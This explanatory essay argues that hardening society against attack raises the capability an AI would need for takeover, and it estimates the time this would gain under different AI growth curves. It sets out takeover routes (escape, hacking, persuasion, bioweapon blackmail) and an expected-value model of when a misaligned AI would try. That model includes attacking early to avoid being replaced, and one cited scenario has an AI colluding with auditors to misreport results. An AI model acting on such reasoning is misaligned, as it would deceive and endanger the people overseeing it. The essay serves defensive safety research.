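# Hardening society to raise the capability an AI would need for takeover

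## Takeover, hardening and the speed of AI progress

In the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), hardening means making society harder to attack or quicker to recover, for example through secure software, early detection of new diseases and backup power. Much of the work on these measures is aimed at criminals or terrorists with AI tools. Some researchers hope the measures would also delay an AI takeover. An AI system would presumably need to be more capable to seize control of a well-defended world than a poorly defended one, so a successful attempt would have to wait for a more capable system. That would give people more time to notice the danger and act, though how much more depends on how fast AI improves.

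### Misalignment, takeover and decisive advantage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train a system towards a target they can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a system trained to lower reported crime might learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. Even if the target is sound, the system may learn a different goal that scored equally well in training.

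AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems with goals people do not share gain lasting control over the most important decisions, against human wishes. Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, loss of control, for any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Their glossary also includes a "passive" form, in which people gradually lose control without an attack because they rely on AI for so many decisions. Hardening is mainly a response to attacks, and a defense such as a firewall does little against an AI system that already runs the network at its owner's request.

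The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose books include *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position a takeover would need, which is a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. The hardening argument starts from the observation, made in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, that the size of the lead needed depends on the rest of the world. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today.

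Readers of the book discussed historical examples in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. One participant proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology brought down two empires. Others objected that European diseases had helped the Spanish and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied years later that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. If he is right, defending against takeover requires more than secure computers.

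Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more sceptical in the same discussion. He noted that the billion-dollar project the group was considering would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times more productive. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict, because the world of 2014 was completely unprepared for one. But he said he would be "quite surprised" if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. That expectation now looks optimistic, since Bengio and colleagues describe many of the measures meant to make society resilient to AI as early-stage or lacking systematic evaluation.

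Takeover is also harder than destruction, because an AI trying to rule has to survive any retaliation. An AI could do enormous damage without any prospect of ruling afterwards. Defences that prevent takeover for a while may therefore still leave an AI able to cause a catastrophe.

### Hardening and resilience

Hardening has recently become more central to AI safety research. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Casper and Mindermann (2026) made societal resilience a separate pillar alongside risk assessment, safe development and control. They reasoned that growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

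*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful framework, which separates two kinds of response. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI systems exist, or who can use them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given, and changes the rest of society so that they do less harm. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Jamie Bernardi's shorter essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones and new attitudes to drink-driving all helped reduce deaths without making cars slower.

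In the 2024 paper, AI causes harm in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Society can intervene before each step. The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent e-mail tailored to one recipient, in this case to steal a company's secrets.

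| Step to interrupt | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability-modifying | The developer trains its model to refuse requests for fraudulent e-mails |
| Diffusion | Capability-modifying | The developer cuts off customers who break its terms of use |
| Use | Adaptation: avoidance | The company makes staff names and contact details hard to find |
| Initial harm | Adaptation: defence | The company trains staff to recognise suspicious messages |
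| Impact | Adaptation: remedy | The company keeps false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files mislead the buyer |

Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation because they expect control over AI development and diffusion to weaken. Training the language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can remove safeguards, and thieves can steal models. Restrictions that block bad uses also block good ones, such as a medical student's questions about virology.

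These reasons concern dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, so they apply less well to takeover. The paper's example of loss of control is gradual, with companies, governments and armies leaving more and more high-stakes decisions to AI, and its remedies include audits, human sign-off and protection for whistleblowers. A takeover attempt could also begin before a model is widely available. Casper and Mindermann note that developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight. This complicates the paper's recommendation to give defenders the best AI systems while the widely available ones lag behind, because if the best system is misaligned, defenders would be relying on the attacker.

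The scheme still applies if one starts from the final impact and works backwards, as the paper advises. Here the final impact is lasting AI control, and the "use" is the takeover attempt. The initial harm might be that copies of the system are running on computers its developer cannot reach, or that a regional power grid has gone down. Avoidance means denying the system something it needs, such as rented computing power or made-to-order DNA. The paper's other route to avoidance, the threat of punishment, presumably works better on people than on software. Defence means patching software and splitting networks into isolated sections. Remedy has to come early, while people still control enough to carry out repairs.

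Resilience is a related term that writers use loosely. Bernardi and colleagues use it to mean society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Bengio and colleagues mean the ability of societal systems to absorb shocks, adapt to them and recover. Hardening includes resilience in either sense, as well as prevention, which aims to stop the shock from happening. A hospital prevents an attack by keeping intruders out of its computers, and is resilient if it can still treat patients using paper records and backup power after a break-in. In practice the two overlap. The measures that Bengio and colleagues list as resilience-building include offline backups, which help only after a breach, and a second proof of identity at log-in, which makes a breach less likely.

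Resilience may also give a government more options in an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes in resilience the ability to survive a deliberate shutdown of critical infrastructure, because containing a runaway system might require one. The paper calls resilience measures "highly tractable" compared with slowing AI development or solving alignment. They may well be easier to start, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective such measures are against AI risks, and drew their examples from older dangers such as ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics.

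### Takeoff

Seat belts had decades to spread, while the danger they guard against stayed much the same. Defenses against AI takeover may have less time, and the danger may grow while people are building them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Its length determines how many defensive projects people can finish before it ends.

Bostrom distinguished three speeds, which *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of Grace's reading group, sets out. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He reasoned from a simple formula:

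rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and outside engineers supply a steady effort, intelligence grows linearly. If the system itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence, growth becomes exponential and each doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance also falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom called the point at which the system becomes the main source of its own improvement the crossover, and thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

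Grace was not persuaded, and her example shows why crossover is hard to reach. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its own staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A project has to produce most of what goes into its own progress before this feedback matters much. Grace thought the step from "more effort" to "enough effort for explosive growth" was the weakest in the argument.

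Predictions of a takeoff lasting minutes or days have since become less common. They relied on a system reaching human level with large resources still unused, such as internet text it had not yet read and cheap hardware its owners had not yet bought. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why developers would not use those resources earlier. Developers now train their models on enormous amounts of web text and fill whole data centres with chips, so further gains would have to come mostly from research. Even if AI systems do the thinking, progress also requires running experiments, training the next model and building more hardware, and faster thinking does not speed all of these up equally. So a "fast" takeoff now usually means one lasting less than about a year, and a "moderate" one lasts from about a year to several years. On Bostrom's scale both would be moderate.

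Months would still be fast for the institutions that have to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that decisions would have to be made far faster than human institutions are built for, with little room for slow trial and error. AI developers in 2026 already use their internal models across the whole organisation, including to build new models, so the feedback loop is no longer only hypothetical. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include working out how plausible and how close an unmanageable intelligence explosion is.

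### The missing unit

Intelligence has no natural scale on which to measure the speed of AI progress. Another participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer that can calculate twice as many square roots as another in the same time is twice as smart. Or is it smarter by some fixed amount, because the extra power lets it forecast the weather a few days further ahead? A doubling on one measure can be a modest constant step on another, so progress across the same series of machines can look exponential or linear depending on the measure.

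Today's systems are also uneven. They have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, a pattern Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". A takeover would probably require several abilities, including hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, and a system could lack one of them even if its average performance were high.

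Researchers rely on proxies for AI capability. One is task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. Another is a composite index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single number. Neither was designed to measure the ability to take over, and "twice as capable" means little unless the reader knows which measure has doubled.

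Defences have no natural unit either. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed judging a country's readiness for AI risks by indicators such as how widely organisations install security patches and how large its medical stockpiles are. When they tried the method on Australia, they could not easily tell whether its performance was good enough, because they had no agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries.

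Estimating the value of hardening requires a measure of AI capability, a measure of defence, and an estimate of how much later a successful takeover would become possible if defences improved by a given amount.

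## Why better defences would raise the threshold

Even without agreed units, one can set out the case for hardening as five premises:

1. Whether a takeover attempt succeeds depends on the AI's capability relative to society's defences.
2. For any given state of those defences, there is some lowest capability at which an attempt would probably succeed. This is the takeover threshold.
3. Hardening raises the threshold.
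4. AI capability takes time to grow from the old threshold to the new one.
5. People can use that time to make a takeover less likely.

If all five premises hold, hardening has some value even if it only delays when a takeover attempt could succeed. Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise, because hardening one part of society may leave the threshold unchanged, and other changes may lower it in the meantime.

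### Capability relative to defences

Kaj Sotala (2018) gave an early statement of the first premise in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a blog post about the many ways AI could cause a disaster. He asked how good an AI would have to be in a particular field before it became dangerous, and thought the answer depended heavily on context. For instance, the level of skill in biological warfare that would pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself against biological weapons.

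A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Sotala's post concluded that work on the risks from pandemics or nuclear weapons might also reduce the risk from AI, since a hostile AI could use them as tools, but was unsure whether this should much change how people value that work. Another commenter asked what might help against an AI too weak for complete domination. Sotala assumed that something would, but found it hard to know what.

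Better defences are less certain to help against extremely capable systems. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, has pointed out that the classic arguments about takeover depend heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, by many different methods. Ordinary defences would hardly matter against a system like that. Carlsmith thinks the choices facing earlier and weaker systems matter too, and hardening could plausibly hold those systems back.

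The second premise simplifies by assuming a single "lowest capability". Sotala used the term "crucial capabilities" for the few abilities that a takeover requires, and named social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. An AI could be mediocre at everything else and still be dangerous. Different mixtures of abilities might also work equally well, so an AI that was brilliant at hacking could need little skill at persuasion. Strictly, the threshold separates the combinations of abilities that are enough for a takeover from those that are not. Treating it as one number works only while those abilities improve roughly together.

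Defenders will have AI as well, so the threshold may move as AI improves. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same system can favour attackers in one domain and defenders in another. The most detailed domain-by-domain assessment is a forum post, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, in which Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) judged biology to favour attackers strongly and computer security to favour them moderately. They called these estimates speculative. They also noted that AI systems defending on behalf of a company or government would have to obey the law, while a rogue system could steal money and break into data centres. The defenders would have some advantages, such as public credibility and help from the authorities.

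### Routes and steps

Any takeover needs a route, which is a series of steps such as escaping from the developer's computers, acquiring resources and disabling opposition. If one step fails, the route fails, so the capability a route requires is the capability its hardest step requires. An attacker who can choose between routes will prefer the one that requires least. This gives a simple rule:

threshold = the lowest requirement among all routes, where each route's requirement is that of its hardest step

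Suppose there are three routes to takeover, requiring an AI to be 5, 6 and 7 doublings above today's best system, measured by task length. These figures are invented, but the rule applies to any others.

| Hardening | Route A | Route B | Route C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| A raised by 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| A and B raised by 4 each | 9 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| All three raised by 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

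Routes A, B and C initially require 5, 6 and 7 doublings, and the easiest route sets the threshold. Hardening A by 4 doublings raises the threshold only from 5 to 6, because B is then the easiest route. Hardening both A and B by 4 raises it to 7, the level C requires. The threshold rises by the full 4 only if defenders harden all three routes by that amount. Hardening B alone doesn't raise it, since A still requires only 5.

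A route to takeover requires as much capability as its hardest step. Say that route A has three steps, which require 2, 3 and 5 doublings. Making the first step harder by 2 doublings changes nothing, because it would then require 4 and the third step already requires 5. Making it harder by 4 raises the requirement for the whole route from 5 to 6. A country could therefore make large improvements to its defences without raising the threshold.

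Defenders should therefore look for steps that many routes share. For example, if every route required an AI to run thousands of copies of itself outside its developer's control, protecting the world's data centres would raise the capability needed for all of them. It is hard to say whether any such step exists. Barten and Martin thought an AI might be able to take over with only a small economic footprint, in which case denying it money and computing power would achieve less than defenders might hope.

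A further complication is that routes to takeover may help each other. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage and stressed that they could occur together. An AI that had gradually built up power might later find a way to become far more capable, and would then be starting from a strong position.

The second problem is worse for the argument. Sotala expected dangerous combinations of abilities that nobody had thought of yet. If the example had a fourth, unknown route that required 5.5 doublings, all the work on A, B and C would raise the threshold by only half a doubling. Defenders can reduce this problem with general measures, such as backups and emergency planning, that do not depend on guessing the attacker's plan. But they cannot tell how high the threshold is from the known routes alone.

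### The single domain theorem

Barten and Martin stated the problem of the weakest route more precisely. Safety engineers often compare layered defence to a stack of Swiss cheese, in which every slice has holes but a threat gets through only if the holes line up. Barten and Martin argue, in what they call the "single domain theorem", that this protection fails if an attacker can beat the defenders in just one domain, such as hacking, manipulating people or inventing new technology, and winning there is enough for takeover. The strength of the defences in other domains then makes no difference.

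This conditional statement is true and hardly needs proof, because it only applies the rule about the easiest route to a route that runs through a single domain. Its importance depends on whether any domain is enough for takeover by itself.

Barten and Martin's example suggests such domains may be rare. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. They present this as a short sequence that defenders would have to interrupt, but it requires skill at hacking, persuasion and operating a weapon, and the AI must then survive whatever governments do next. Better security at any of these points could stop the attempt.

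They also suggested that the ability to create an extraordinarily deadly biological weapon might be enough for takeover, but admitted that they did not know how strong an ability in one domain would have to be. Mass destruction would not necessarily give an AI lasting control. A disease that killed most people would also kill those who run power stations and repair data centres, so an AI that still needed them could not rule for long.

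The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* has a convenient way of writing this down, in which a disaster D happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone:

D = (C1 and C2) or C3

The single domain theorem concerns whether any single ability is enough for takeover. If no such ability exists, an AI might need both the ability to cause a devastating pandemic and the ability to keep its own hardware running without people. Defenders could then prevent takeover by blocking either one.

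This reply seems strong as long as AI systems depend on human labour for electricity and repairs. It weakens as robots take over that work, because C2 would then hold without the AI having to do anything. It also applies less to blackmail, since an AI that only threatens to release a disease keeps its workforce alive.

### How the threshold can fall

In 2021 Martin, with help from Sam Clarke, compared seven published stories of AI takeover and examined which assumptions each one depends on. They found that, roughly, the more competently people make the crucial decisions, and the weaker the competitive pressure on them, the more capable AI systems have to be for disaster to occur. That is close to the third premise, but with good decisions in place of good defences. The finding describes the logic of the stories, though, and Martin and Clarke warned that they might have misread some of them.

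Their comparison also shows how much depends on where the AI systems start. Four of the seven stories make the contrast clear.

| Scenario | Starting position | What the AI systems need for takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One new system with almost no resources, which may first have to escape | The ability to gain a decisive advantage from almost nothing |
| Flash economy | Many capable systems that spread within months | Time to build their own infrastructure, since they cannot take over on release |
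| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Systems that already control factories, drones and other physical resources | Hacking, and possibly control of drones or advanced nanotechnology |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Systems to which people keep handing more decisions | Effectively nothing, because they never attack |

The systems in the third story need less advanced technology than the brain in a box because they are already embedded in the economy. Sotala made a similar point with an extreme case. Someone authorised to launch a great power's nuclear weapons could start a world war with only human intelligence. An AI's position can make up for what it lacks in capability, so the threshold can fall even when defences haven't weakened, because companies and governments have given AI systems more to control.

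Apollo Research tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In its playbook for policymakers, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argued that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" unless it manages current trends carefully. In this state, advanced AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. Society could reach this state before anything goes wrong, but a catalyst such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control.

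Stix and colleagues expect society to become more vulnerable to loss of control because AI capabilities are likely to keep improving, and economic and strategic pressure will push organisations to use AI in more critical work and give it wider access. Their argument is theoretical, and they chose not to estimate probabilities or capability thresholds. Their "loss of control" also covers more than takeover, including events that people could still contain at great cost. But they seem right about the direction of the effect. If hardening raised the threshold from 5 doublings to 7 while wider deployment lowered it by 3, the threshold would end up at 4, leaving society more exposed than when it began.

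One proposed remedy is to give each system only the permissions its task requires. For example, an AI that plans maintenance for a power grid might need to read the sensors but not to switch off substations. Limits like these keep the threshold from falling, which may be easier than raising it again later. They become harder to maintain as granting extra permissions becomes more profitable.

### When an AI would try

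The threshold is the capability at which a takeover attempt would probably succeed, but an AI might try earlier or later. Carlsmith's framework for AI power-seeking treats the chance of success as one of several incentives. The others include how much the AI would value the world after a takeover, how strongly it objects to the actions required, how bad failure would be for it, and how well it could do by behaving.

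A simple calculation captures most of this. Let p be the AI's chance of success, S the value it places on success (after subtracting any dislike of the methods), F the value of failure and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. An AI that weighs its options by expected value will attempt a takeover only if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

which, provided it prefers success to failure, is the same as

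p > (B − F) ÷ (S − F)

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, good behaviour at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. It would then prefer to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 60 per cent. If failure is worth −100, because people would respond by deleting it and every similar system, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent. Hardening society lowers the chance of success, so an AI that would otherwise have attacked may prefer to cooperate.

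Carlsmith also sees an advantage in leaving an AI fewer routes to takeover. If an AI has many ways to take over, training it to dislike lying may achieve little, since it can pick a way that involves no lies. If it can succeed only by deceiving people or hacking data centres, even a rough aversion to those things might stop it. Hardening could therefore make imperfect training more useful, provided developers can instil such aversions.

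But suppose an AI expects its developer to replace it next month, and being replaced is as bad for it as failing. Then B equals F, and any chance of success above zero is worth taking. Toby Ord, a philosopher quoted by Barten and Martin, warned that such a model might "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". Sotala described the same result from competition between AI systems, where each attacks early, at poor odds, because a stronger rival may soon make its odds worse.

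Hardening would make more of these systems' takeover attempts fail, even if it did not deter them. A failed attempt would at least give people a warning, but it could still be terrible. Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a position from which an AI could threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, even if it could never dominate the world.

If an AI cares about the distant future and nobody is about to replace it, it can wait until its capabilities pass the raised threshold. People would gain time, but they might see nothing during that time to persuade them they needed it.

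### Three effects of hardening

Hardening can raise the capability an attacker needs, lower the chance of success at every level of capability, or set a limit that no capability can overcome. A company that fixes the easily found faults in its software raises the capability needed, because an intruder then has to find the harder ones. A random inspection that catches one in five intruders, regardless of skill, lowers every intruder's chance of success. A valve that can only be turned by hand sets a limit, because no program can turn it remotely.

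These effects lead to different outcomes as AI improves. Suppose an AI has an even chance of success at 5 doublings of task length above today's best system, and its odds triple with each further doubling. The table shows its chance of success without hardening and with an example of each effect.

| Doublings above today | No hardening | Requirement raised by 2 doublings | Chance cut by a fifth | Limit of 20% |
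|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | 90% | 50% | 72% | 20% |
| 9 | 99% | 90% | 79% | 20% |
| 11 | over 99% | 99% | 80% | 20% |

Raising the requirement gives excellent protection against the weakest systems and almost none against the strongest. It moves the threshold, here the capability at which the chance of takeover reaches 50 per cent, from 5 doublings to 7. The delay in months depends on how quickly capability doubles. Cutting the chance by a fifth moves the threshold by only about half a doubling, but it keeps a one-in-five chance of stopping even the strongest system in the table. The limit makes no difference to the weakest system, but it keeps the chance below 50 per cent however capable the system is.

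Defensive measures often combine these effects. Splitting a network into isolated sections makes an intruder work harder and gives defenders more chances to notice it. The simple rule about the hardest step leaves out this second benefit. If a route has four independent steps and an AI has an 80 per cent chance at each, its overall chance is about 41 per cent. Halving its chance at any one step lowers that to about 20 per cent, even if that step was not the hardest. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a system that can defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next.

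Barten and Martin wrote that defensive AI might delay the point of takeover or prevent it altogether. A lasting limit would be far more valuable than a delay, and researchers at the RAND Corporation have argued that some limits hold however capable an AI becomes. Martin also thought there might be hard limits to how good persuasion tools could become.

But blocking one route to takeover still leaves others. A hand-operated valve stops an AI only if the AI cannot persuade, pay or threaten someone to turn it. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an imperfect defence will fail at least once. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 59 per cent.

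Recovery works after some defences have failed. The researcher Ross Gruetzemacher has claimed that enough resilience could make even a loss of control recoverable. If so, an AI would have to keep power as well as seize it, which adds a step to every route to takeover.

### Time, and what people do with it

The fourth premise, that capability takes time to grow, fails if capability jumps. In the brain-in-a-box stories, an AI improves so quickly after its release that nobody can stop it, and a threshold two doublings higher might delay it only slightly. Ordinary progress could also bring smaller jumps, because developers train models in generations. Hardening gains no time if the next generation exceeds both the old threshold and the new one. But if the new threshold is just above that generation's capability, hardening delays the danger until the following generation arrives.

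The fifth premise faces a more ordinary problem. Martin and Clarke observed that in slow takeover stories, AI succeeds because people respond ineffectively, rather than because it moves too fast for them. People have years, and they see accidents, but they keep deploying AI because it is profitable. In one story, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent quarterly results without any matching revenue. People respond to such failures with patches and better oversight, and carry on automating. More time alone would not have saved them. Martin did find a more hopeful precedent in the Cold War, when many near misses occurred but none led to nuclear war. He took this as a sign that strong pressures push people away from the very worst outcomes.

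Carlsmith suggests using the extra time to put weaker AI systems to work on alignment research, computer security and better methods of control. This could make a modest delay more valuable than it looks, if those systems are trustworthy enough to use. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, expected the kind of defences they propose to provide "months to years of improved safety", though he gave no calculation for the figure. He thought they would work against roughly human-level AI but not against a superintelligence able to invent and plan far better than humans, so people would need to have found a more permanent solution by then.

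Hardening might also change how fast AI develops. Barten and Martin hoped that strong defences could reduce the need for difficult international measures such as a pause in AI development. If governments believed this too early, they might give up a pause of several years for defences that gave them a few extra months.

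## Calculating the time gained

The time gained by hardening is the gap between when AI would have crossed the old takeover threshold and when it crosses the raised one. The calculation needs only school algebra, but the answer ranges from weeks to years depending on the assumptions. The inputs below are illustrations unless a named forecaster chose them. Capability is measured on a single scale, such as task length, starting from today's best system.

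Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a general formula for the time AI takes to reach any level of capability. Divide the climb into many small steps. Each step takes its own size divided by the speed at which capability is growing at that level, and the total time is the sum of all the steps. To find the time gained, add up only the steps between the old threshold and the new one:

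time gained = sum, from the old threshold to the new one, of (size of step ÷ speed of growth at that level)

The time gained depends on how fast AI is improving when it reaches the old threshold, which may be very different from today's rate.

### Steady growth

If every doubling takes the same time, the sum reduces to a multiplication:

time gained = doublings added to the threshold × doubling time

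Raising the threshold by three doublings, at 4 months each, gains 12 months. Nobody knows where the threshold is, but the gain is the same whether it rises from 3 doublings above today's best system to 6 or from 10 to 13.

Only doublings added to the threshold itself count toward the time gained. In the earlier example, hardening route A by 4 doublings raised the threshold by 1 doubling, so at 4 months per doubling it would gain 4 months rather than 16.

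Even steady growth can be too fast for hardening to gain much time. Forethought considers a case in which AI research speeds up tenfold but the curve keeps its shape, so a decade of progress happens every year. The same three doublings would then gain just over five weeks.

Developers release models in generations, so capability rises in steps and the formula is right only on average. Suppose a new generation arrives every 8 months and adds 2 doublings, which averages 4 months per doubling. If the threshold is at 3 doublings, the second generation crosses it in month 16. Raising the threshold to 4 gains no time, because that generation reaches exactly 4. Raising it to 5 delays the crossing until the third generation, in month 24, and gains 8 months.

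### Accelerating growth

Now let the first doubling take 4 months and each later one 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 3.2 months, the third about 2.6, and the tenth about half a month. If T is the length of the first doubling and r the ratio between one doubling and the next, the time needed for n doublings is

T × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

which here is 20 × (1 − 0.8^n) months. As n grows, 0.8^n shrinks towards zero, so all the doublings together, however many there are, take 20 months.

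| Doublings completed | Months since the start | Months left for all later doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

Raising the threshold from 3 doublings to 6 gains about 5 months. Raising it from 10 to 13 gains about 1 month. If hardening adds k doublings to a threshold at n, the formula is

time gained = T × r^n × (1 − r^k) ÷ (1 − r)

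The last column of the table gives the upper limit on the time that any finite raise can gain. When the threshold is at 3 doublings, no amount of hardening can gain more than 10.2 months, and three extra doublings gain almost half of that. Gaining 10 months would require 17 extra doublings, compared with two and a half under steady growth. Those 17 doublings would make the required capability more than 100,000 times as high on whatever measure is in use.

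Forethought describes how the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled this kind of growth in 1985. In his model, AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time the next one takes, so the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, all within 4 years.

A gentler version appeared in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, much faster and more cheaply. It started with the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every 4.5 months. It gave substantial probability both to that doubling time staying constant and to each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last, and a smaller probability to each taking 10 per cent more. Lifland and Jurkovic have since replaced this model, but its three curves show how much the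 time gained depends on whether the doubling time shrinks, stays constant or grows.

| Change in each successive doubling | Months gained by raising the threshold from 3 to 6 doublings | Months gained by raising it from 10 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| No change | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 10% longer | 19.8 | 38.6 |

When the threshold is distant, the same hardening gains about nine times as much time on the slowing curve as on the accelerating one. The three curves would be hard to tell apart over the first few doublings.

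*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist and blogger titotal, objects to the accelerating curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reaches any threshold within 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting task length in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

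This result is discouraging for hardening, because making the world 36 doublings harder to take over would affect the curve the same way as starting 36 doublings further back. But the result follows from the chosen equation, and titotal found the evidence for that equation weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that people need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because far more tutorials and worked examples exist for short tasks than for long ones.

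*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges important limitations and a few outright errors in the forecasters' model. After the forecasters addressed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, one median arrival date moved from August 2027 to November 2029. This 27-month correction is more than twice the time gained from three doublings of hardening in the steady example.

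Doublings could also get shorter because AI systems increasingly do AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the earlier forecast, simulates two opposing effects. AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, which shortens the next doubling, while new ideas get harder to find, which lengthens it. The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until developers get more computing power.

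Even clear evidence of acceleration wouldn't establish that the doublings have an end date. Forethought gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would eventually outgrow any exponential but never become infinite. Raising the threshold from 3 doublings to 6 would gain about 2.7 months, and raising it from 10 to 13 would gain about 1.7. Each extra doubling would gain less time than the one before, but a large enough increase could still gain any amount of time. Early data could look much the same whether or not the doublings have an end date, so a figure like the 20 months above is not a known deadline.

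### Ceilings and minimum times

In reality, AI capability presumably stops growing at some level. If hardening raises the takeover threshold above that level, AI never reaches the threshold. In the 0.8 example, raising the threshold from 10 to 13 doublings gained about a month. If capability stopped growing at 12 doublings, the same increase would prevent a takeover for as long as that limit held.

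A ceiling also helps if it is slightly above the new threshold, because growth slows as capability approaches it. A common way to model this is the logistic curve, in which growth begins as an exponential and then levels off. Take a curve whose doublings at first take 4 months, and raise the threshold by one doubling in three different places:

| Threshold, as a share of the ceiling | Months gained |
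|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 4.1 |
| From 25% to 50% | 6.3 |
| From 45% to 90% | 13.8 |

Defenders would therefore like to know how high the ceiling is, but nobody knows. Forethought lists several possible kinds, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, available training data and intelligence itself. Some of these are temporary. Takeoff might stall at the limits of today's chips, for example, and resume when better ones arrive. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Houlden estimated how much room for improvement is left, but one of them called the estimates of these limits "especially speculative" in the comments and accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than their model allowed.

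The pace of improvement is also limited if each round takes some minimum time. Forethought calls the length of a round the generation time, and thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. If each round improves capability by a fixed proportion, a minimum generation time also sets a minimum doubling time.

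Suppose that in the 0.8 example no doubling can take less than a month. The eighth and all later doublings would then take a month each. Raising the threshold from 10 to 13 would gain 3 months instead of 1, and the 20-month limit would disappear. Raising it from 3 to 6 would still gain about 5 months, since those doublings all take longer than a month. So slow steps in AI development make hardening more valuable mainly when the threshold is high.

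### What counts as a doubling

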